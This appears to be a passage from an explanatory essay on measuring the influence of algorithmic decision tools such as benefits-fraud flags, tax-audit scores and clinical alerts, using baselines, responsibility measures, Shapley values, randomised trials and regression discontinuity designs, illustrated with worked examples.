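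The formula compares people's chances because two random draws would pick mostly different people. Counting the people whose outcomes differed would make a second lottery appear to influence results compared with the first. Comparing chances correctly gives a difference of zero between the two lotteries.

Suppose staff choosing 400 claims themselves would have caught 80 frauds, 50 of which the software also catches. The software adds 120 − 50 = 70 refusals and prevents 80 − 50 = 30 others, so it changes the outcome of 100 claims, or 1.0%. If staff had examined every claim in full, they would have refused all 500 fraudulent ones. Compared with that baseline, the software changes 500 − 120 = 380 outcomes, or 3.8%.

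| Baseline | Refusals under the baseline | Outcomes that change | Share of all claims | Share of claims that officials refuse under at least one method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 claims at random | 20 | 130 | 1.3% | 96% |
| 400 claims that staff choose | 80 | 100 | 1.0% | 67% |
| Every claim | 500 | 380 | 3.8% | 76% |

The shares of all claims are low because 95% of claims are honest, and officials who make no mistakes will pay those whatever the software does. So a navigation app that changes 18% of drivers' choices doesn't necessarily have more influence than this software. An office that wants its software to look unimportant will quote the shares of all claims and leave out the last column.

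An office could also report only the net change. With the software, it refuses 120 − 80 = 40 more claims than with staff selection, or 0.4% of all claims. This is less than half of the 1.0% of claims whose outcomes actually changed. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a change with an average effect of zero can still harm many people. If the office knew only the totals of 120 and 80, it could conclude only that between 40 and 200 outcomes had changed. The number would be 40 if the software caught everyone the staff would have caught, and 200 if it caught none of them. *What's the Harm?* shows how to narrow such ranges using data on individuals' characteristics, but the result is usually still a range.

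All these figures also leave out the investigation itself. Compared with random selection, the 400 flagged claims go from a 4% to a 100% chance of investigation, and the 9,600 others from 4% to zero:

(400 × 0.96 + 9,600 × 0.04) ÷ 10,000 = 768 ÷ 10,000 = 7.7%.

About 638 of those 768 claims are honest. These honest claimants get their money under either method, but the software determines which of them must first explain themselves to an official. An office can therefore make the software's influence appear to be 1.3% instead of 7.7% by counting only final decisions. The 7.7% does not depend on the software's accuracy, since any fixed list of 400 claims would produce it.

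### Which baseline to use

Most disagreements about an algorithm's influence arise from the choice of baseline. Random selection holds staff time constant, so any change must come from how the office picks its cases. It also doesn't depend on the skill or prejudices of particular employees, which makes offices easier to compare. The objection is that hardly anyone proposes that a benefits office pick its cases at random, and that doing better than random selection is no great achievement.

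*What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, a paper on American social policy, argues for comparing algorithms with the method they would replace, since an agency with limited resources has to set priorities with or without an algorithm. In social policy, that method often gives priority to certain categories of people, and *A Baseline that Matters* proposes using such categories as the standard benchmark. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* takes a similar view of a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils are at risk of not graduating. The system's value depends on how much better it identifies these pupils than the state's existing policies do.

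Existing practice can leave a lot of room for improvement. Using data on Italian sole traders, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of tax audits with an equal number chosen by an algorithm would raise the evasion detected by as much as 39%. But using existing practice as the baseline treats whatever staff did before as neutral. Software that perfectly imitated a prejudiced caseworker would have no influence by this measure, even though it would select people with the same prejudice. The baseline can also disappear once software replaces the staff's own selection, as may have happened in Amsterdam.

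Full review comes closest to what a rejected applicant may feel entitled to, which is to have a person consider their case. But using it as the baseline counts the effect of a staff shortage as the software's influence. Even perfect software would miss 100 of the 500 frauds if it could flag only 400 claims, so limited capacity accounts for 1.0 of the 3.8 percentage points and poor selection for the other 2.8. The 3.8% is also effectively an error rate. Staff selection would differ from full review in 420 cases (4.2%) and random selection in 480 (4.8%), so software that selects better has less "influence" on this measure.

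Supporters of full review can reply that capacity is also a choice. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) studied a Norwegian system that gave taxpayers a risk score between 0 and 1. It estimated that audits brought in more than they cost for scores above a threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, counting the extra tax people paid in later years. The authority audited only people with scores above a cut-off of at least 0.82. It could have audited many more people at a profit, so one can't assume that a tight budget made it unavoidable to leave out everyone below the cut-off.

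The best baseline depends on the question. Managers deciding whether to keep the software need to know what staff would do without it. A claimant who complains that nobody read the file needs a comparison with full review, and an auditor comparing two models can use random selection. An organisation might calculate all three percentages and publish only the lowest. To avoid that suspicion, it can choose a baseline before it sees the results and publish the number of claims behind each percentage.

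### Dividing the outcome between people and software

Some researchers avoid the choice of baseline by measuring how much of the outcome the person accounts for. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) does this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The person's share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows everything the automation produced, divided by the uncertainty there was to begin with:

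human share = H(outcome | automation) ÷ H(outcome).

Officials refuse 1.2% of claims. Someone who knows only this has 0.094 bits of uncertainty about whether a given claim will be refused, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Someone who also knows which claims the software flagged has no uncertainty about the 9,600 unflagged claims, because officials pay them all. Each flagged claim has a 30% chance of refusal, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Flagged claims are 4% of the total, so the average over all claims is 0.04 × 0.88 = 0.035 bits. The officials' share is this remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty, or 38%.

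This method needs only the office's ordinary records, but it can't distinguish judgement from noise. Officials who refused a random 30% of flagged claims would also have a share of 38%. If the office flagged 800 claims, as in the earlier example, the officials' share would rise to 50%, even though their skill had not changed and the software was producing more refusals.

Another measure of influence is how people respond to a prediction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, defines "algorithmic sensitivity" as the change in decisions when staff see a more favourable prediction for the same applicant. If staff admit 40% of applicants with the favourable prediction and 30% with the unfavourable one, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points. This is a good measure of the influence of advice, and it doesn't require assuming which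 decisions are right.

Sensitivity can be a badly misleading measure of a flag's influence. The officials in the benefits office never make mistakes, so once they open a file, they would reach the same decision whatever score they saw. The office could truthfully report a sensitivity of zero. But officials open only the files that the software flags, so a flag raises the chance that they refuse a fraudulent claim from zero to 100%.

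### Two filters that exclude the same person

Suppose an employer rejects applicants who fail a knock-out question or get a low score from a model, and one applicant does both. Removing either filter alone would not have changed the outcome, because the other would still have excluded this person. A simple counterfactual comparison therefore assigns no influence to either filter, even though no person read the application.

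The same problem affects measures that researchers use in practice. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) measures how far one moving agent, such as a vehicle, limits where another can safely go. When two agents accelerate towards a third from opposite sides, the third has no safe move, but each of the other two scores zero because the collision would happen even without it. According to the paper, its measure works only for individuals, and such cases require a measure for groups.

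Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a solution that gives degrees of responsibility. They count the fewest other things, k, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question, and define

responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1).

If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is decisive, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Each of the two filters, the question and the model, would become decisive only if the other were removed, so k is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2.

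Later versions of the theory reach the same answer slightly differently. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) defines causes so that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one. In this example, the cause is the two filters together. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) defines a factor's responsibility as 1 divided by the number of factors in the smallest cause that contains it, so each filter's responsibility is again one half.

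These numbers are not shares of a whole. Suppose the employer rejects only people who fail both tests. Removing either filter would now save the applicant, so each has a responsibility of 1, and the total is 2. Those who want shares that add up to 1 can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does. One adds the factors in every possible order and averages the difference that each makes when it arrives. For factor i among n factors, this is

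sum over J of [|J|! × (n − |J| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(J with i) − v(J)],

where J is any group of the other factors, |J| is its size, and v is 1 if a group is enough to exclude the applicant and 0 if not. When either filter is enough, the question makes a difference of 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of one half.

| Rule for an applicant who fails every test | Simple counterfactual, for each test | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley value |
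| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failing either of two tests is enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only failing both tests is enough | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Failing any one of ten tests is enough | 0 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

The Shapley value is the same in the top two rows, but the difference between them matters a lot to an applicant. Under the rule in the second row, getting the employer to drop one test would be enough. Chockler and Halpern's measure distinguishes the two rows, which makes it more useful to someone trying to fix the process.

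The order of the tests can also matter. If the employer asks the question first, the model never scores the applicant, and Chockler and Halpern give the model no responsibility. The question's responsibility is 1 if we allow a hypothetical situation in which the question is removed and the model still doesn't reject the applicant, just as it didn't in reality. It is 1/2 if we exclude that situation because the model would have rejected anyone with this application. For software, 1/2 seems the better answer, because the employer can run the model on the old application and see what it does. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later version of the paper, handles such choices by ranking the hypothetical situations.

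An employer who installs a filter may not know whether another one will make it redundant. For such cases, Chockler and Halpern define a "degree of blame", the person's average responsibility across the situations they considered possible beforehand. If the employer thought there was an even chance that the model would reject the same applicant, the blame for adding the question would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If the employer were certain that the model would reject the applicant, the blame would be ½.

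There is some evidence that degrees of responsibility match how people think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure was better than a simple counterfactual at predicting how people assigned responsibility within a group. The measure worked less well for database queries. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), researchers who applied it there got unintuitive rankings and replaced it with a measure of causal effect.

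The measure is also easy to exploit. An employer who installed ten copies of the same filter would reduce each one's responsibility to a tenth without improving any applicant's chances. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law often takes a stricter approach, in which one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because another also caused the injury, and the victim can recover the full amount from either. An auditor can do something similar by comparing the outcome with all the filters on to the outcome with all of them off. It makes sense to divide the effect among the filters only after that comparison.

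### Switching the algorithm off for random cases

In the worked example, we know what staff would have done without the software. A real office would have to find out, most directly by running a randomised trial. It could randomly split the 10,000 claims in half, then let the software choose 200 claims from one half and staff choose 200 from the other. On average, officials would refuse 60 claims in the software's half and 40 in the staff's half, or 1.2% and 0.8% of the claims in each. The margin of error on this 0.4-percentage-point difference would be about ±0.4 points, so even a full year of claims would barely be enough to detect it.

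The trial as described gives only the net change. To count all the changed outcomes, the office must also run the software in the staff's half and record its flags without showing them to anyone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call this silent deployment in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Suppose the hidden flags include 25 of the 40 frauds that staff catch. Because the office divided the claims at random, it can infer from the other half that about 60 of the hidden flags are on fraudulent claims. The software would therefore have added 60 − 25 = 35 refusals and lost 40 − 25 = 15. That makes 50 changes in 5,000 claims, which is the correct figure of 1.0%.

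The child-protection trial in *Better Together?* shows that the net change can be close to zero even when an algorithm affects which cases people select. Teams ordered about as many investigations with the risk score as without it, but with the score they investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, while their decisions about other children changed little. An average over all the children would understate the score's effect on those with the highest scores.

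An algorithm can influence decisions without improving them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first field trial that gave a judge risk scores for randomly chosen criminal cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the trial and found that the scores did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. That could happen if the judge ignored the scores, or if the scores changed as many decisions for the worse as for the better. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviews the wider evidence and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

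All of these trials tested advice, since the judge and the child-protection staff dealt with every case whether or not they saw a score. An office that used the same design to test a flag, hiding the score but still sending officials the claims the software had picked, would find almost no effect. To measure the flag's effect, it would also have to switch off the selection.

People's behaviour also changes as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took this into account. Staff may come to rely on the software too much, or start to ignore it after many false alarms. If the same official handles some cases with the software and others without it, experience with one kind of case affects the other, which can make the comparison wrong.

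The staff baseline therefore depends on whether staff have already come to rely on the software. Suppose staff who had never used it would catch 80 frauds a year, but staff who have relied on it for five years would catch only 60 without it. A trial that switched the software off today would measure its effect as 120 − 60 = 60 extra frauds caught a year. But the office catches only 120 − 80 = 40 more than it would if it had never bought the software. The other 20 are frauds that staff have lost the skill to find on their own.

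Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that can separate these effects. Some staff have the tool throughout the trial and some never have it, while others gain or lose it at staggered dates. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether using it weakened or improved the former users' own skills. The design needs many more staff than a simple trial, and a small office may not have enough.

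### Comparing cases just above and below the cut-off

An organisation that cannot run a trial may be able to estimate the flag's influence by comparing claims that score just above its cut-off with claims just below. The two groups are nearly the same, but only claims above the cut-off get a flag. If the refusal rate jumps at that point, the flag is the likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

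In the benefits office, the cut-off falls between the 400th and 401st claims. Suppose 8% of the claims near it are fraudulent. Officials refuse 8% of the flagged claims just above the cut-off and none of the unflagged claims just below, so the flag raises refusals there by 8 percentage points. Across all flagged claims the increase is 30 points, because fraud is much more common at the top of the ranking. An office could therefore understate its software's influence by quoting the result at the cut-off as if it applied to every flagged claim.

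Løyland and colleagues used this design on the Norwegian tax audits of 2014. A machine-learning model had scored people who claimed large deductions, and the authority audited everyone above the cut-off. Officials corrected the returns of 63.0% of the people just above it. They corrected 12.0% of returns just below it, because other checks had picked out some of these people. Crossing the cut-off therefore raised the chance of a correction by about 51 percentage points. The two percentages are averages over a narrow band of scores, so a small part of the gap may reflect the slightly higher risk of the people above the cut-off.

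The comparison is credible because taxpayers could hardly have controlled which side of the cut-off they fell on. The model combined around 50 characteristics, and the authority set the cut-off based on how many audits it could carry out. Løyland and colleagues also checked that people on the two sides were similar in age, sex and previous claims.

Random audits from a year earlier provide a baseline for Norway. The authority audited 15,000 randomly chosen people who had claimed large deductions and corrected 20.4% of their returns. Audits of people just above the cut-off led to a correction about three times as often. The effect continued into the following year, when people just above the cut-off claimed about 10,900 kroner less in deductions of their own than those just below it. A count of corrected returns would not include this reduction.

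Hospitals have used the same method to evaluate alerts. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared patients whose scores were just above or just below the level at which software warned staff that a patient was getting worse. Emergencies such as a transfer to intensive care were 10.4 percentage points less common among patients just above that level. The main analysis included only 963 of the 9,938 patients, and the data are compatible with a reduction of 0.8 to 20.1 points.

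This study classified each patient by the highest score during their stay, which creates a problem because an alert can affect later scores. Hait (2026) shows how in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*. Suppose a patient's first score is just above the cut-off, and the next would have been far higher without an alert. The alert leads to treatment that keeps the next score down, so the patient's highest score stays just above the cut-off. The group just above the cut-off then contains sicker patients than the group just below, which makes the alert look less useful than it is.

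In one of Hait's invented examples, where alerts lower some patients' later scores and raise others', a true fall of 4 percentage points in risk appears as a rise of 1 point. Looking at a narrower band of scores doesn't correct the error, but using each patient's first score does, provided that early and late alerts work equally well. Hait did not reanalyse the hospital's data, so the example is a reason for caution about the hospital's result but doesn't show that it is wrong. A benefits office would have the same problem if it rescored claims after every contact with an official, but not if it scored each claim only once.

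A cut-off can also affect people on both sides of it. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) studies a scholarship for pupils who ranked highly enough. Receiving it helped sixth-grade pupils, but pupils' response to the threshold had a sizeable negative effect on later achievement, so awarding the scholarship by rank may have been a bad idea overall. In a benefits office, the response might be helpful, because some people who know that software checks claims may decide not to submit a fraudulent one, whatever score it would have received. Fraud would then decrease on both sides of the cut-off, and comparing the two sides would not show the decrease.
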